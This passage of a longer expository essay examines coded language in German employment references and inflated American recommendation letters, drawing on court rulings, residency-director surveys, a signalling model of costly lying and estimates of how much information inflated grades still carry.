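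In the spring of 2000, one chamber of the regional labour court in Hamm twice ruled that the phrase always denies the quality named. Most legal commentators rejected this.

The judges started from how an unbiased employer who knows the trade and its customary grading phrases would read a reference. The ban does not cover the scale because its grades are part of what the words mean to that reader. For the same reason, neither one court's opinion nor the writer's private intention could settle what *kennen gelernt* means.

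In everyday German, *kennen gelernt* ("come to know") only stresses that someone is speaking from their own experience. In references it is a common expression that can introduce good or bad qualities, and writers normally mean it literally. The judges also recalled a 1972 case in which an employer had "come to know" someone as hard-working, honest and conscientious. The employer later wanted him to pay for missing stock that it had already known about, and the court would not let it go back on its praise. If the phrase had meant that he lacked those qualities, the praise would not have stood in the way of the claim.

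The judges noted that no statistical study supported the customary meaning Mr K alleged, and that he had offered only one passage from the legal literature and four web pages. Hohenheim's list also weakens his theory, because it uses "we came to know Mr Muster as a committed employee" as a model sentence for a 3 and a similar sentence for a 2.

Finally, the judges read the reference as a whole. They said that taking single phrases out of a reference risks distorting them, because their meaning depends on context. Everything around the disputed words was favourable, from the praise for Mr K's great commitment to the overall grade of 2. An employer who secretly thought him lazy would hardly have added that he was always ready to work late. Mr K lost and had to pay the costs of the appeal.

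The result seems right, but the line between a customary scale and a secret code is less clear than the ruling suggests. Suppose Weuster and Scheer had surveyed personnel managers and found that most read *kennen gelernt* as a denial. A finding like that helped to establish the phrases of the satisfaction scale, but it would presumably have made *kennen gelernt* unlawful, since the judges treat a reference as false if its language shows the employer distancing itself from the literal words. So a shared understanding among readers cannot be the only difference between a scale and a code.

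Part of the answer may be how the insider's reading differs from the outsider's. An insider reads "to our full satisfaction" as weaker praise than an outsider does, but would read the alleged code as the opposite of praise. This explanation works well for the middle of the scale but badly near the bottom, where the employer claims to be satisfied, by and large, with deficient work. Long use and public documentation help to explain why the courts tolerate the wording there, although the lists have also publicised plenty of forbidden codes.

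Some codes lie outside the wording. The chamber in Nuremberg warns firms against hinting with exclamation marks, question marks, italics or quotation marks. Völksen (2017), in *Unterzeichnung eines Arbeitszeugnisses*, describes a dispute over how a managing director signed a reference. The regional labour court in Hamm held in 2016 that he must sign it as he signs other important company documents. An odd signature has no literal meaning that the employer could rely on, so the judges did not have to weigh one reading against another.

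### The trouble with translation lists

Mr K's web pages were examples of what the judges called translation lists, which set reference phrases beside their supposed real meanings. The judges objected mainly that the lists mostly take examples from court cases and print them without context. A phrase is therefore not always negative just because it appears on a list. Weuster and Scheer had warned of the same danger of misreading in their handbook.

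The judges showed how the compiler of a list can attribute criticism to the wrong word. Such lists often quote the sentence "we came to know him as an *umgänglich* employee", where *umgänglich* means easy to get along with. The adjective has an ironic ring in references, so the criticism may well come from it. A compiler who attributes the criticism to "came to know" creates a code that seems to apply to every sentence with the same verb.

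Mr K's evidence was also somewhat circular, because lists like the ones he cited can make one judge's opinion look like a common reading. The chamber in Hamm said the phrase had a hidden meaning, compilers copied that meaning into their lists, and Mr K then cited the lists as proof that people understood the phrase that way.

Professionals can also pass on coded meanings that have no source. Laskawy and Lomb, writing for other lawyers three years after the ruling, cite it for the claim that a string of superlatives implies the employee lacks the qualities praised. The judgment contains no such rule, though readers may well distrust a reference that gushes. Mr K's reference was full of strong words ("very interested", "highly motivated", "very high"), and the judges took them as consistent signs of a good grade.

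Laskawy and Lomb list "sociable" as a recognised code word for alcohol problems and "healthy self-confidence" as one for arrogance. The leaflet from Nuremberg is more careful, and says that a similar phrase about an employee's sociable manner "presumably" means a drinking problem. It adds that everything depends on the context and advises firms not to use any of the phrases it lists. Neither publication cites a ruling or a survey to show that "sociable" is understood this way, and a manager who uses the word because people enjoyed working with a colleague may never have heard of the code.

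That advice is sensible for a single firm, but if every careful employer stopped writing "sociable", the word could end up mainly in references by people who did not know the code or wanted to use it. An imagined code can also become real if enough personnel managers learn it from the same lists. The judges' test allows for this, since they asked whether such an understanding *had developed* and found that by 2011 it had not.

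Doering, in a bachelor's thesis that draws on Weuster and Scheer, writes that readers have to examine every formulation closely. This is good advice for an employee checking a draft, who can still ask for changes. For a reader deciding about an applicant, the federal court's approach is safer. A phrase that looks suspicious is a reason to check the surrounding sentences, and if they are all favourable, the suspicion is probably wrong.

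### One reference read from start to finish

The following reference is invented, and every sentence in it is of a common type.

> Ms Lehmann worked for us from 1 March 2021 to 31 August 2024 as a field sales representative for kitchen equipment. She kept her product brochures in good order, prepared quotations and visited customers in northern Hesse. She was always punctual and made every effort to win new customers. She completed the tasks assigned to her to our satisfaction. Her conduct towards superiors and colleagues was beyond reproach. Ms Lehmann is leaving us at her own request. We wish her all the best for the future.

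Read literally, this reference describes a reliable woman who was tidy, punctual and keen. Her employer was satisfied, her colleagues had no complaints, and she left by choice.

A personnel manager would probably start with the fourth sentence, where "to our satisfaction" is a 4. The rest of the reference fits that grade. It mentions the brochures before the customers, although a sales representative's job is to sell. The employer leaves out turnover and says that Ms Lehmann made an effort to win new customers, but not that she won any. "Beyond reproach" is a 3 for conduct on the Nuremberg scale, but the sentence leaves out customers. The employer neither thanks her nor regrets her departure, and its good wishes match a 5 on Hohenheim's list. Decoded, the reference means that she was agreeable in the office, weak at selling and possibly difficult with customers.

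Some of these conclusions are firmer than others. The firmest are the grade of 4 and the reading of "made an effort" as failure, because the scale is settled and the federal court has recognised the reproach in that phrase. The omission of turnover is a strong hint if sales references customarily mention results, which seems likely, though a court would have to establish it. The trouble with customers is a guess, because the writer may have copied the sentence from a warehouse worker's reference. The closing line might be cold or might be the firm's standard ending, and the mention of punctuality adds nothing to what the missing turnover already suggests.

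The writer may even have liked Ms Lehmann. The owner of a firm with six employees may write one reference every few years and think that "to our satisfaction" is a compliment. By the standard in Mr K's case, that would not help her, because a knowledgeable employer would still read the phrase as a 4. If the owner thought her work was good, the reference would be untrue despite his good intentions.

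She could contest most of it. If the firm had no records to support the 4, it might have to give her a 3. She could also ask it to add customers to the conduct sentence, relying on the 2008 ruling about the editor. She could not require the firm to thank her or express regret that she was leaving.

Suppose the firm agreed to change only the fourth sentence, to "always to our full satisfaction". The overall grade would be a 2, but the brochures, the fruitless effort and the missing customers would remain. The surrounding sentences would then contradict the grade, unlike those in Mr K's reference, which confirmed it. A personnel manager might suspect that Ms Lehmann had negotiated for that sentence and overlooked the others.

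## Why American recommendation letters are inflated and how readers decode them

No American statute requires a professor to write a favorable letter. She may refuse to write for a student, or she may agree and then write that he was the weakest in his year. If that is true, he can't make her change it, even by going to court. Professors still praise nearly everyone, and other professors have complained about this for decades. R. B. Friedman's complaint, "Fantasy Land", appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983.

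Missing criticism is easier to count than exaggeration. *Reference letters for subspecialty medicine residency positions* (Chopra, Joneja and colleagues, 2020) examined 715 letters for Canadian doctors applying to train in a branch of internal medicine such as cardiology. Canada, like the United States, assigns trainees to hospitals through a national matching service, with letters in each file. Based partly on a survey of programme directors, the researchers counted a comment on an area for improvement as one of five marks of a good letter. Only 62 of the 715 letters contained one. Programme directors, who read the most letters, included such a comment in 36 of the 201 they wrote. Supervisors who had met the trainee on a visiting rotation did so in 3 of 116.

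### Why writers praise

Most writers want the student to get the place. The professor has taught the student and may meet them again, while the reader is often a stranger who will never learn what the professor really thought. Schools have a stake too. According to Psychiatric News' *Traditional Letters of Recommendation Need a Rewrite, Say Psychiatry Educators*, evaluators judge medical schools partly by how many of their students find training places, so the deans who write each student's official evaluation may overstate everyone's prospects.

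Some of the praise is honest, though. Students choose whom to ask, and advisers tell them to ask people who will be enthusiastic. In The DO's *How to get a good letter of recommendation for residency* (2019), an article for osteopathic medical students, a doctor recommends explicitly asking for a *strong* letter, since otherwise "it can go either way". The University of Washington (2015) advises its faculty to turn down any student they can't honestly recommend strongly. If everyone followed this advice, every letter would be both enthusiastic and honest, but a reader could not tell these letters from exaggerated ones. She might learn more by asking why a student's file has no letter from the surgeon he worked under for two months.

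Writers who would rather not exaggerate have to take into account that others do. *Evaluation of the Current Perspectives on Letters of Recommendation for Residency Applicants* (Shultz, Mahabir and colleagues, 2012), a survey report on plastic surgery, describes writers who use extreme language because they fear that anything milder would do the student a disservice. The fear is reasonable, since 14 of the 34 anesthesiology directors who listed weak words for Jn Pierre and colleagues named "good". If a professor thinks a student is good and writes exactly that, these readers will think less of the student than she does.

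Competition for places adds to the pressure to inflate. Barron, Bezanson and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Letters of Recommendation in Astronomy and Astrophysics Graduate Admissions*, describe doctoral programmes that receive hundreds of applications, with three letters each, for fewer than twenty offers. Committee members have to skim, and they often search the letters for red flags. A reader with 300 files and 15 places needs reasons to reject applicants, and one frank sentence about a student's untidy code is enough. The eleven astronomers describe letter inflation "where every student walks on water". They are campaigning to replace most letters with portfolios of students' work, and they rely on experience rather than statistics, but the pressures they describe could arise in any popular subject.

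Writers limit their praise mainly to protect their own reputations. The University of Washington warns its faculty that undeserved praise will hurt their future students, because directors will stop believing their letters. That risk matters to someone who writes to the same programmes every year. The 28 plastic surgery directors who answered Shultz and colleagues strongly agreed that knowing the author makes a recommendation more convincing (4.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5). A surgeon who writes one letter every three years has much less to lose. This may partly explain why less experienced writers tend to give higher ratings, a pattern that *Confidence of Faculty in Writing Letters of Recommendation for Pediatric Fellowship Applicants* mentions from earlier research. They may also have met fewer trainees to compare with.

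### The right to see the letter

Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, students at an American college that receives federal money may inspect the records it keeps on them, including letters of recommendation, but the law gives them no say over what the letters contain. Students may waive this right of access for confidential letters about admission, a job or an honour. The college may not make the waiver a condition of admission or financial aid, and on request it must tell the student who wrote the letters. The right covers only students who attend the institution, so rejected applicants can't use it to see the letters a university received about them.

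Students normally decide whether to waive access to their letters before the professor starts writing, and the professor and the reader can usually find out what they decided. For example, the template in the Association of Pediatric Program Directors' *Guidelines for Writing Letters of Recommendation in Pediatrics* (2023) ends with a line where the writer states whether the student has waived access.

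This is enough to make nearly everyone waive the right to read their letters, even if nobody forces them. A student who expects a splendid letter gives up little by waiving, so she does. Readers can then infer that the students who keep the right have, on average, more to worry about. A moderately confident student doesn't want to be mistaken for a worried one, so she waives too, and the same reasoning then leads less confident students to waive.

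Some students resent not knowing what their letters say. Penn State's *Ethical Issues of Writing Recommendation Letters*, a chapter of teaching material, begins with cases of misconduct. One graduate student, tipped off by another, hacked into an adviser's computer and found that the letter was indeed unflattering. Another broke into the graduate office to photocopy a confidential file, and the university expelled the student.

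American professors usually praise students even when the students have waived their right to read the letter. German managers can justify their praise by saying that the employee will read the reference and may sue over it, but these professors can't. This makes it less likely that lawsuits alone explain German courtesy references, although the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle the question.

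Fear of a defamation suit is another common explanation for missing criticism. A student who sued would have to show that the professor made a false factual claim that damaged the student's reputation. Truth is a complete defence, courts generally don't treat honest opinion as defamation, and most states protect references that people give in good faith to someone with a proper interest in them. A professor who writes that a student missed four deadlines out of ten, and can prove it, runs little risk of losing. She would still have to spend time and money defending herself, and the same worry leads many American companies to confirm only a former employee's job title and dates. But a student who never reads the letter will rarely discover anything to sue over. Fear of a suit also doesn't explain exaggerated praise, such as calling an average student the best in ten years.

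### The phrases readers look for

Since almost all letters are favourable, readers look for differences in the kind of praise. Researchers have studied this most closely in the selection of doctors for residency, usually by asking programme directors how they interpret particular phrases.

In the anesthesiology survey by Jn Pierre and colleagues, 48 of 62 respondents looked for keywords. Twenty of those 48 named "top x % of students" as the mark of a strong letter and 19 named "we are recruiting this candidate", while "outstanding" got eight mentions and "best" seven. Unlike the adjectives, a percentage commits the writer to a comparison with other students, and a statement about recruiting commits her to saying that her own department wants the candidate. The University of Washington likewise advises writers to say if they would want the student in their own residency.

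*Dear Program Director* (Saudek, Saudek and colleagues, 2018) is a much larger survey. Of the 1,079 directors of paediatric residencies and fellowships who were approached, 468 responded. They rated eleven common phrases from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). "I give my highest recommendation" was rated highest and "showed improvement" lowest. A statistical analysis sorted the phrases into three groups, with average ratings of 4.4, 3.4 and 2.6.

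Even the lowest of these averages is close to the scale's midpoint of 3, so the directors on average took the "negative" phrases as only mildly bad news. Their ratings for that group had a standard deviation of 0.6, so perhaps a quarter of them rated those phrases at the midpoint or higher. Saudek and colleagues conclude that directors interpret the phrases consistently. That seems fair for the order of the three groups, but a writer who means "showed improvement" as a serious warning can't count on every reader to take it that way.

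The same team later gave a similar survey to directors in surgery and internal medicine. According to a review in *Speaking in Code?*, on the ICE Blog of Canada's Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons, directors in all three specialties read "exceeded expectations" as positive and "showed improvement", "overcame personal setbacks" and "performed at expected level" as negative. They would therefore count it against an American trainee if a supervisor wrote that he did what was expected, whereas a German employee would get a grade of 3 for the same comment.

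Readers in all three specialties rated a plain "I recommend" as neutral. The anesthesiology survey called the missing adverb a red flag, but it based this on answers from about three of the 34 people who listed weak words. The larger surveys suggest that most readers treat the phrase as faint praise rather than a warning.

Other words have no settled meaning. Seven of the 34 anesthesiology directors named "strong" as a sign of weakness, and two others named it as a sign of strength. In this respect, the American code is less developed than the German satisfaction scale.

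The most valued phrase has also lost some of its value. Towaij, Raîche and colleagues, in *Everyone Is Awesome*, read all 343 letters that Canadian medical graduates submitted to the general surgery programme in Ottawa in 2019. More than half of the applicants (64 of 113) had a letter ranking them in a top percentage of their peers, which ranged from the top 1% to the top 33% and averaged about 9%. Fifty-one applicants were called the "best", or a synonym, in at least one letter.

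The writers may all have been honest, because each was comparing the applicant with different students, and people who apply for surgery may be better than average. But the word "best" conveyed little. If each applicant had three writers, and each writer used the word at random for 18% of students, about 51 applicants would get it at least once and about ten at least twice. In Ottawa nine applicants got it at least twice, so those whom one surgeon called the best were no more likely than others to be called the best by another. Applicants with a "best" did score somewhat higher when the programme reviewed their files (20.4 against 16.7), but the reviewers could see the letters when they scored.

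### Writing in code on purpose

In the later surveys, Saudek's team asked directors whether they had ever used code words themselves. *A novel faculty development tool for writing a letter of recommendation* (Saudek, Treat and colleagues, 2020) reports that a majority admitted they had, for below-average applicants. Linda Snell, who reviewed the surveys for the ICE Blog, gives the example of "imminently about to blossom", which means that a trainee is in the lowest quarter.

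Letter writers can use surveys of readers as guides to wording. In her slides *How to Write a Good and Honest Letter of Recommendation*, Berlacher, a cardiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, discusses the 2018 paediatric survey and asks how to write honestly about one's worst trainee. She advises writers to stick to facts, be specific and offer to talk on the phone. Her last suggestion, which she follows with a question mark, is to use the phrases that readers perceive negatively, and she lists "solid performance", "showed improvement" and "performed adequately".

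The question mark is justified. A phrase like that may convey an honest opinion to a reader who knows the surveys, and it spares the writer from stating a criticism openly. It also does what section 109 forbids in Germany, because it conveys an unfavorable message in friendly wording. This coded use makes the phrase more dangerous for anyone who means it literally, such as a supervisor who was delighted by how much a resident learned in a month and wrote that he "showed improvement".

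In its paediatric guidelines, APPD warns that "showed improvement" by itself often suggests below-average work. It asks writers who mean it as a compliment to describe the result, for example that a student's ward presentations were as good as those of excellent interns by the end of the month. The guidelines also provide plain language for middling students. One of the four levels of readiness is "competent in all characteristics; expected to be competent intern". A director can take this literally, though a writer who uses it has to trust that other writers are being equally modest. *Guidelines for Writing a Narrative Letter of Recommendation for a Residency Applicant*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes a national framework as recommended but not required.

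### Whether readers get the message

Readers can agree about a phrase and still misjudge what a particular writer meant by a whole letter. To test this, Pianello and colleagues asked one anesthesiology programme director to choose five past letters he or she had written, one for each step on a five-step scale from "outstanding" to "problematic" applicant. Other directors then graded the same letters without knowing that each was meant to fit a different step. Only ten of the 34 directors invited took part, and not all of them graded every letter.

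| What the writer meant | Rated outstanding | Rated excellent | Rated very good | Rated acceptable | Rated problematic | Average (1 = best, 5 = worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Excellent | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Very good | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Acceptable | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Problematic | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.1 |

The researchers stress the rank correlation of 0.80 between the writer's grades and the readers', where 1 would mean that both put the letters in the same order. That is high, and no reader put either of the two weakest letters in the top two grades. But only 22 of the 46 ratings matched the writer's grade exactly.

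The averages in the last column show how both can be true. Readers gave the "excellent" and "very good" letters practically the same ratings, and they hardly separated the "acceptable" letter from the "problematic" one. They seem to have sorted the writer's five kinds of letter into three. That is enough for a good rank correlation when the letters range from outstanding to problematic.

The errors matter most for the weakest applicants. Three of nine directors thought the letter about the problematic applicant described a very good one. With a real application, they might have invited someone a colleague had tried to warn them about. Three others read the merely acceptable applicant as problematic, which would have been unfair to that applicant. When asked which words had struck them, the directors gave answers with no clear pattern, apart from "outstanding" in the strongest letter. Several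 mentioned the general tone or a lack of strong adjectives.

Orthopaedic surgeons seem to be worse at interpreting letters. In *Are Narrative Letters of Recommendation for Medical Students Interpreted as Intended*, Egan, Dashe and colleagues (2021) studied how residency programmes read narrative letters, because these are almost always positive. According to Pianello and colleagues, writers' intentions correlated poorly with readers' interpretations, and the readers agreed about as poorly with one another. Shultz and colleagues cite an earlier radiology study in which two experienced reviewers read identical letters and seldom agreed about the candidate.

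The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. Pianello's letters were deliberately spread over the whole scale. In an ordinary pile, most letters are near the top, where the table suggests that readers have trouble telling "excellent" from "very good". If the orthopaedic letters were bunched there, one would expect a low correlation even from readers as good as Pianello's.

Ten readers are too few to settle the matter either way. If three of nine misread a warning, the true share among all such directors could be anywhere from about 7% to about 70%, by the usual statistical method. The 46 ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all concern five letters by one author, and someone else's letters might be much clearer or much harder to read. The researchers found no difference between new and experienced directors, but with ten people they could have detected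 only a very large one. Even a study this small can show that a misreading happens, and this one shows that people who read such letters for a living can take a warning for a compliment.

The trial also removed the writer's signature, which readers normally rely on. A director who has received letters from the same colleague for ten years knows what she means by "excellent." This probably matters a good deal, because writers have their own habits. Barron and colleagues quote a summary of a 1981 psychological study by Baxter and others, in which two letters by one writer about different applicants agreed more than two letters by different writers about the same applicant. The neurology directors in the 2026 interviews similarly complained that keywords change meaning from school to school.

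Readers do agree about common phrases when they share a list. In a 2020 study, Saudek and colleagues built a scoring sheet that gave each phrase between +2 and −2 points. Raters who used it on 30 letters to a single paediatric programme agreed closely about the phrases (0.82 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less about how well the letters described the applicants' abilities (0.28). The close agreement on phrases is not surprising, because the sheet had already set their values, and nobody asked the writers whether the scores matched what they had meant. Even letters for applicants in the lowest third of the programme's list had a positive average score, 2.3 points, compared with 5.7 in the top third.

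### The California case of Randi W.

These cues help only if the writer reveals some doubt. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), the Supreme Court of California considered letters that revealed none. Favourable letters from officials at a man's former school districts had helped him get a job as a vice principal in another district. A 13-year-old girl, Randi W., said that he sexually assaulted her in his office, and she sued the earlier employers. According to her complaint, officials there knew that he had been accused of touching girls or making sexual remarks to them, and that he had left jobs under pressure as a result. The letters did not mention this. One official praised his part in making a campus safe and orderly and recommended him "without reservation".

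The case reached the judges before trial, so they had to assume her allegations were true and decide only whether she could sue on them. They held that she could, because the writer of a recommendation owes third persons a duty not to misrepresent a former employee's qualifications and character if doing so creates a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury to them. The officials had argued that they had only kept quiet, which normally does not create liability. But the court treated the letters as misleading half-truths. Once the writers vouched for the man's character and his dealings with pupils, they could not leave out facts that undercut what they had written.

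A careful reader could not have decoded these letters. The letter for Grice's Mr X and a German cashier's reference without the word "honest" both leave out something that readers expect. But nobody expects a letter about a vice principal to state that no girl has complained about him, so a reader can't infer anything when a letter leaves that out. "Without reservation" is also on the University of Washington's list of recommended phrases, and many people write it out of habit. The court still took the officials' praise as an unqualified assurance that the man was safe around pupils.

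The ruling is narrow, since the writer owes third parties no such duty without a physical injury or a special relationship between the people involved. A hospital's patients could perhaps rely on it if a letter hid a surgeon's drinking, but a department could not if a letter called a dull resident outstanding. The German federal judges made a similar distinction in 1979, when they made an employer pay for not warning a firm about an embezzler, though that harm was financial.

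The California judges also noted that the officials could have avoided liability by disclosing everything or by sending a letter that only confirmed the man's employment. American employers have mostly chosen the second option, which protects them but doesn't help the next employer judge the applicant. A German employer can't do the same if the employee asks for a qualified reference.

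## How much information survives inflation

Exaggeration doesn't have to destroy information. If every professor described her students as one grade better than they were, and every reader knew it, readers could subtract the grade and lose nothing. The German satisfaction scale works this way for anyone who knows it. Readers lose information only when writers use the same words for people they judge differently, and economists have modeled when that happens.

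### A model of exaggeration

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who has information and a receiver who must act on it. The sender wants the receiver to believe something better than the truth, as a professor recommending a student might. The sender can claim anything, but lying has a cost, which rises faster the further the claim is from the truth. The cost may be a penalty after an audit, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying, which experiments have found in people even when they would face no penalty.

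Suppose references award one to five stars, where five is best (German grades run the other way), and equal numbers of workers deserve each rating. Readers know that writers add a star, so they subtract one. A manager is writing about a worker who deserves three stars. She gains 1.5 points for each star readers overrate him by and loses 1.5 points for each star they underrate him by. She also loses 1 point if she exaggerates by one star and 4 points if she exaggerates by two.

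If she writes three stars, readers will take him for a two, and she loses 1.5 points. If she writes four, readers will judge him correctly, and she loses only 1 point, for lying. If she writes five, readers will take him for a four or a five, which gains her about 2.25 points, but she loses 4 for lying, a net loss of about 1.75. So she writes four stars, and her lie only gets readers to judge the worker correctly.

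| Stars deserved | Stars written | What an insider concludes | What an outsider concludes | What an insider concludes if this writer alone is candid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Insiders can still recognise workers who deserve one, two or three stars. They can't separate the fours from the fives, because the manager of a five-star worker has no sixth star to add. Kartik proves a general version of this. On a scale with a top, the worse types reveal themselves through inflated claims, while the best types crowd together on the highest one, however much lying costs. (The writer for the very worst worker has no reason to exaggerate in Kartik's model, since readers will put him at the bottom anyway. In the example, she could as well write one star.)

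An outsider who takes the stars literally overrates everyone by one star, except those who deserve five. The last column is for a writer who won't exaggerate or doesn't know that others do. Her three-star worker looks like a two, and her four-star worker looks like a three. Her honesty hurts all her workers except those who deserve one star or five.

Writers come close to telling the truth when lying would hurt them badly. When it would hurt them very little, nearly all of them use extremely inflated language, and readers can tell few types of candidate apart. Writers may also hold back when a reader is an outsider who would take their praise literally. A professor who overpraises her student to a credulous colleague might land him in a post that is beyond him. But a manager who just wants a departing clerk to be content has no such reason to hold back, because no amount of praise is too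 much for her purpose.

Kartik assumes that people dislike making statements that are literally false, and leaves open what would happen if they cared instead about what the reader will understand. The difference could matter a good deal for references. A professor who believes that everyone discounts "outstanding" may feel no discomfort in using it for a middling student. If this discomfort fades as the custom spreads, the model predicts that more students will be described with the same word.

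We can measure the loss in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With five equally common kinds of worker, the star ratings can convey the following amounts.

| Stars every writer adds | Different ratings in use | Information in a rating (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.72 |
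| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Readers lose 0.4 bits of information with the first added star and 0.72 bits with the last. Modest inflation is therefore fairly harmless to insiders, but the harm grows as more workers reach the top of the scale.

Inflated praise crowds together only if the scale has a top. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) study a scale with no upper limit and find that sophisticated receivers can recover the whole truth however inflated the language, while credulous ones are still deceived. Their examples include academic advisers' overly positive letters. A professor can raise her praise from "the best this year" to "the best in ten years", but no further than the length of her career. German employers have less room because the federal judges saw no need for a grade above "always to our fullest satisfaction", so an employee who deserves better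 than a 1 still gets a 1.

### The 802 German references

The Erlangen-Nuremberg researchers read 802 references from Manpower employees and found a good or very good appraisal in 86.6% of them. Düwell and Dahl, two legal commentators whom the Bundesarbeitsgericht quoted in the dental receptionist's case, concluded that with so many good grades, a reader can no longer learn anything from a reference about how well someone really works.

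Inflated references still carry some information. If 86.6% of references give a grade of "good or better" and 13.4% give a worse one, learning which kind an applicant has provides at most 0.57 bits, a little over half the 1 bit it would provide if the two kinds were equally common. A good grade gives the reader only 0.2 bits, because she expected it, while a worse grade gives her 2.9.

The 86.6% also lumps together the 1s and the 2s. If they were equally common, telling them apart would add another 0.87 bits.

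These figures are upper limits on the information in a grade, and they don't measure accuracy. If managers gave good grades to a random 86.6% of their staff, the figure would still be 0.57 bits, but readers would learn nothing about anyone's work. A milder case is more realistic. Suppose half of all employees deserve a good grade and get one, and generous managers also give one to 73% of the rest, for a total of 86.6%. A good grade then raises the chance that an applicant is good from 50% to only 58%. A worse grade proves that the applicant isn't good. On average, the reader gets about 0.15 bits, roughly a quarter of the maximum.

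Reading a German reference therefore takes two steps. An insider can translate "always to our full satisfaction" into a grade of 2 without losing any information, and in 2014 the judges found no sign that the phrase had slipped to a 3. But judging the quality of somebody's work from a 2 has become much harder, because so many people have one.

The sample also didn't represent the German workforce well. It had too few health workers, which troubled the judges, and nearly half of the references (47.6%) came from commercial and administrative jobs, 17.1% from customer service and sales, 16.2% from industrial and craft jobs and only 2% from research and development. All 802 people had gone to work for the same agency, Manpower. Some may have had poorer references than employees who moved straight into permanent jobs. Others may have left a bad reference at home, or had it improved before Manpower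 saw it, and there is no way to tell which effect was larger. Düwell and Dahl published their article in 2011, so anyone who quotes 86.6% for today's references is assuming that managers haven't changed their habits since.

The commentators whom the judges cited mostly attributed high grades to employers' wish to avoid disputes, though good work could also explain them. Guido Mareck, the director of a labour court, describes a direct exchange of this kind in Lower Saxony in the third part of *Arbeitswelt 2.0* (2014). A man who had worked for a firm for eleven years came back after a long illness, and his employer handed him a notice of dismissal together with an agreement to sign. Under the agreement, he gave up his right to challenge the dismissal in court and received only a reference graded "good" in return.

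He later changed his mind and sued, but lost. The regional labour court held that the employer had made a genuine concession, because the man would otherwise have had to prove good work to get a 2. The waiver would have been invalid only if he had been plainly entitled to the grade. So the 2 could be traded for the waiver because nobody had established that he had earned it. The next employer would see an ordinary 2, with nothing to show how he got it. Mareck advises both sides to settle the full text of a reference when they negotiate the end of a job, and thinks employers have room to be somewhat generous.

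Some readers have started to correct for this inflation. The staff council at TU Dresden explains in a note on reference language that a "good" in a reference is only a "satisfactory" by school standards. It isn't entirely clear whether the council means the word "good" or the grade, but a reader who follows the advice takes one grade off either way, as the insiders do with the stars. If she has already decoded "always to our full satisfaction" as a 2, she will treat an employee who earned that 2 as average.

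If grades overall are distributed roughly as they were in the study, a middling worker who gets an honest 3 falls among those the regional court in Berlin called the weakest 13.4% of employees.

### How well references track performance

Uwe Kanning, a professor of business psychology in Osnabrück, is one of the best-known German critics of references. He told the business magazine impulse that the appraisal in a reference is only about 18% connected with real performance, a figure he credited to a 2016 study.

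That 18% could mean two quite different things. Psychologists usually measure such a connection with a correlation, which is 0 when there is none and 1 when it is perfect. If the correlation is 0.18, reference grades account for only about 3% of the differences in performance (0.18 squared). Of two workers picked at random, the one with the better grade would be the better worker about 56 times in 100. If grades account for 18% of the differences, the correlation is 0.42, and the better grade would be right about 64 times in 100. (Both calculations assume that grades and performance follow the usual bell curve.)

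The first meaning, a correlation of 0.18, seems to fit Kanning's "only" better. *Bestandsaufnahme und Erweiterung um digitale Verfahren bei der Personalauswahl* (Biemann, Vogel and Weckmüller, 2024) reviews how well different selection methods predict later job performance. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions, come first with a correlation of 0.42, followed by job knowledge tests at 0.40. Unstructured interviews reach 0.19. "Only" would be an odd word for 0.42, since references would then be as good as the best method on that list. A correlation of 0.18 would make them about as useful as unstructured interviews, which many firms still rely on.

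Even this comparison is rough, because the interview figures measure performance in the new job, while Kanning's may measure it in the old one. Firms also never find out how well rejected applicants would have done, so researchers correct the raw correlations upwards, and they disagree about how far. References aren't among the seventeen entries in the review's list, but the list includes only methods with a recent estimate above 0.10, so their absence doesn't show that they fail to predict performance.

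Inflation can't fully explain a correlation as low as 0.18. Suppose managers knew exactly how good every worker was but gave only two grades, with the top 86.6% counted as good. If performance follows a bell curve, those grades would still have a correlation with it of about 0.63, compared with 0.80 if only the top half counted as good. The rest of the shortfall must have other causes, such as managers who misjudge people, grades given to avoid conflict, or readers who misunderstand the text.

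To see how much depends on the reader, the *Expertenstudie zur Reliabilität und Validität von Arbeitszeugnissen*, carried out at the university in Erlangen (FAU) in 2014 and 2015, compared practitioners who had experience with references but no training in their language with students who were trained in it. The students agreed with one another more than the practitioners did about which grade a formulation stood for. When the grades of two experts were averaged, they had low to moderate correlations with several measures of performance. Averaging helps because one reader's errors partly cancel the other's.

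The project recommends using references, "in principle", for a first selection of applicants, provided that firms train their readers or at least have two people read each reference. The advice seems reasonable, but a second reader can't correct the writer's mistakes, and trained students may agree well only because they learned the same list.

Kanning is more pessimistic about readers. He says that personnel managers mostly misinterpret the codes, and that even one who knows them can't be sure that the writer did. He adds that even a perfectly honest reference can mislead the next employer, because how well somebody works depends on the team, the tasks and the boss, and all three change with the job. A salesman who did badly under a chaotic manager may do well under a good one.

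Employers still read references. Kanning found in 2016 that more than 80% of them were interested in the description of the tasks and the appraisal of the work, and about 65% in how the previous employer described the person. According to him, many use references to screen out applicants and so lose suitable people at the start. Because grades are a weak signal, it is safer to use a poor one to choose interview questions, which gives the firm a chance to find out that the grade was wrong.

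There is less evidence on American letters. Barron and colleagues pointed out that two professors writing about the same student tend to disagree, which limits how well a single letter can predict anything. Biemann and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Campion and others in which software analysed application documents, including CVs and reference letters, and predicted later performance in training. However, all of the useful information may have come from the CVs.

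### Forms, portfolios and phone calls

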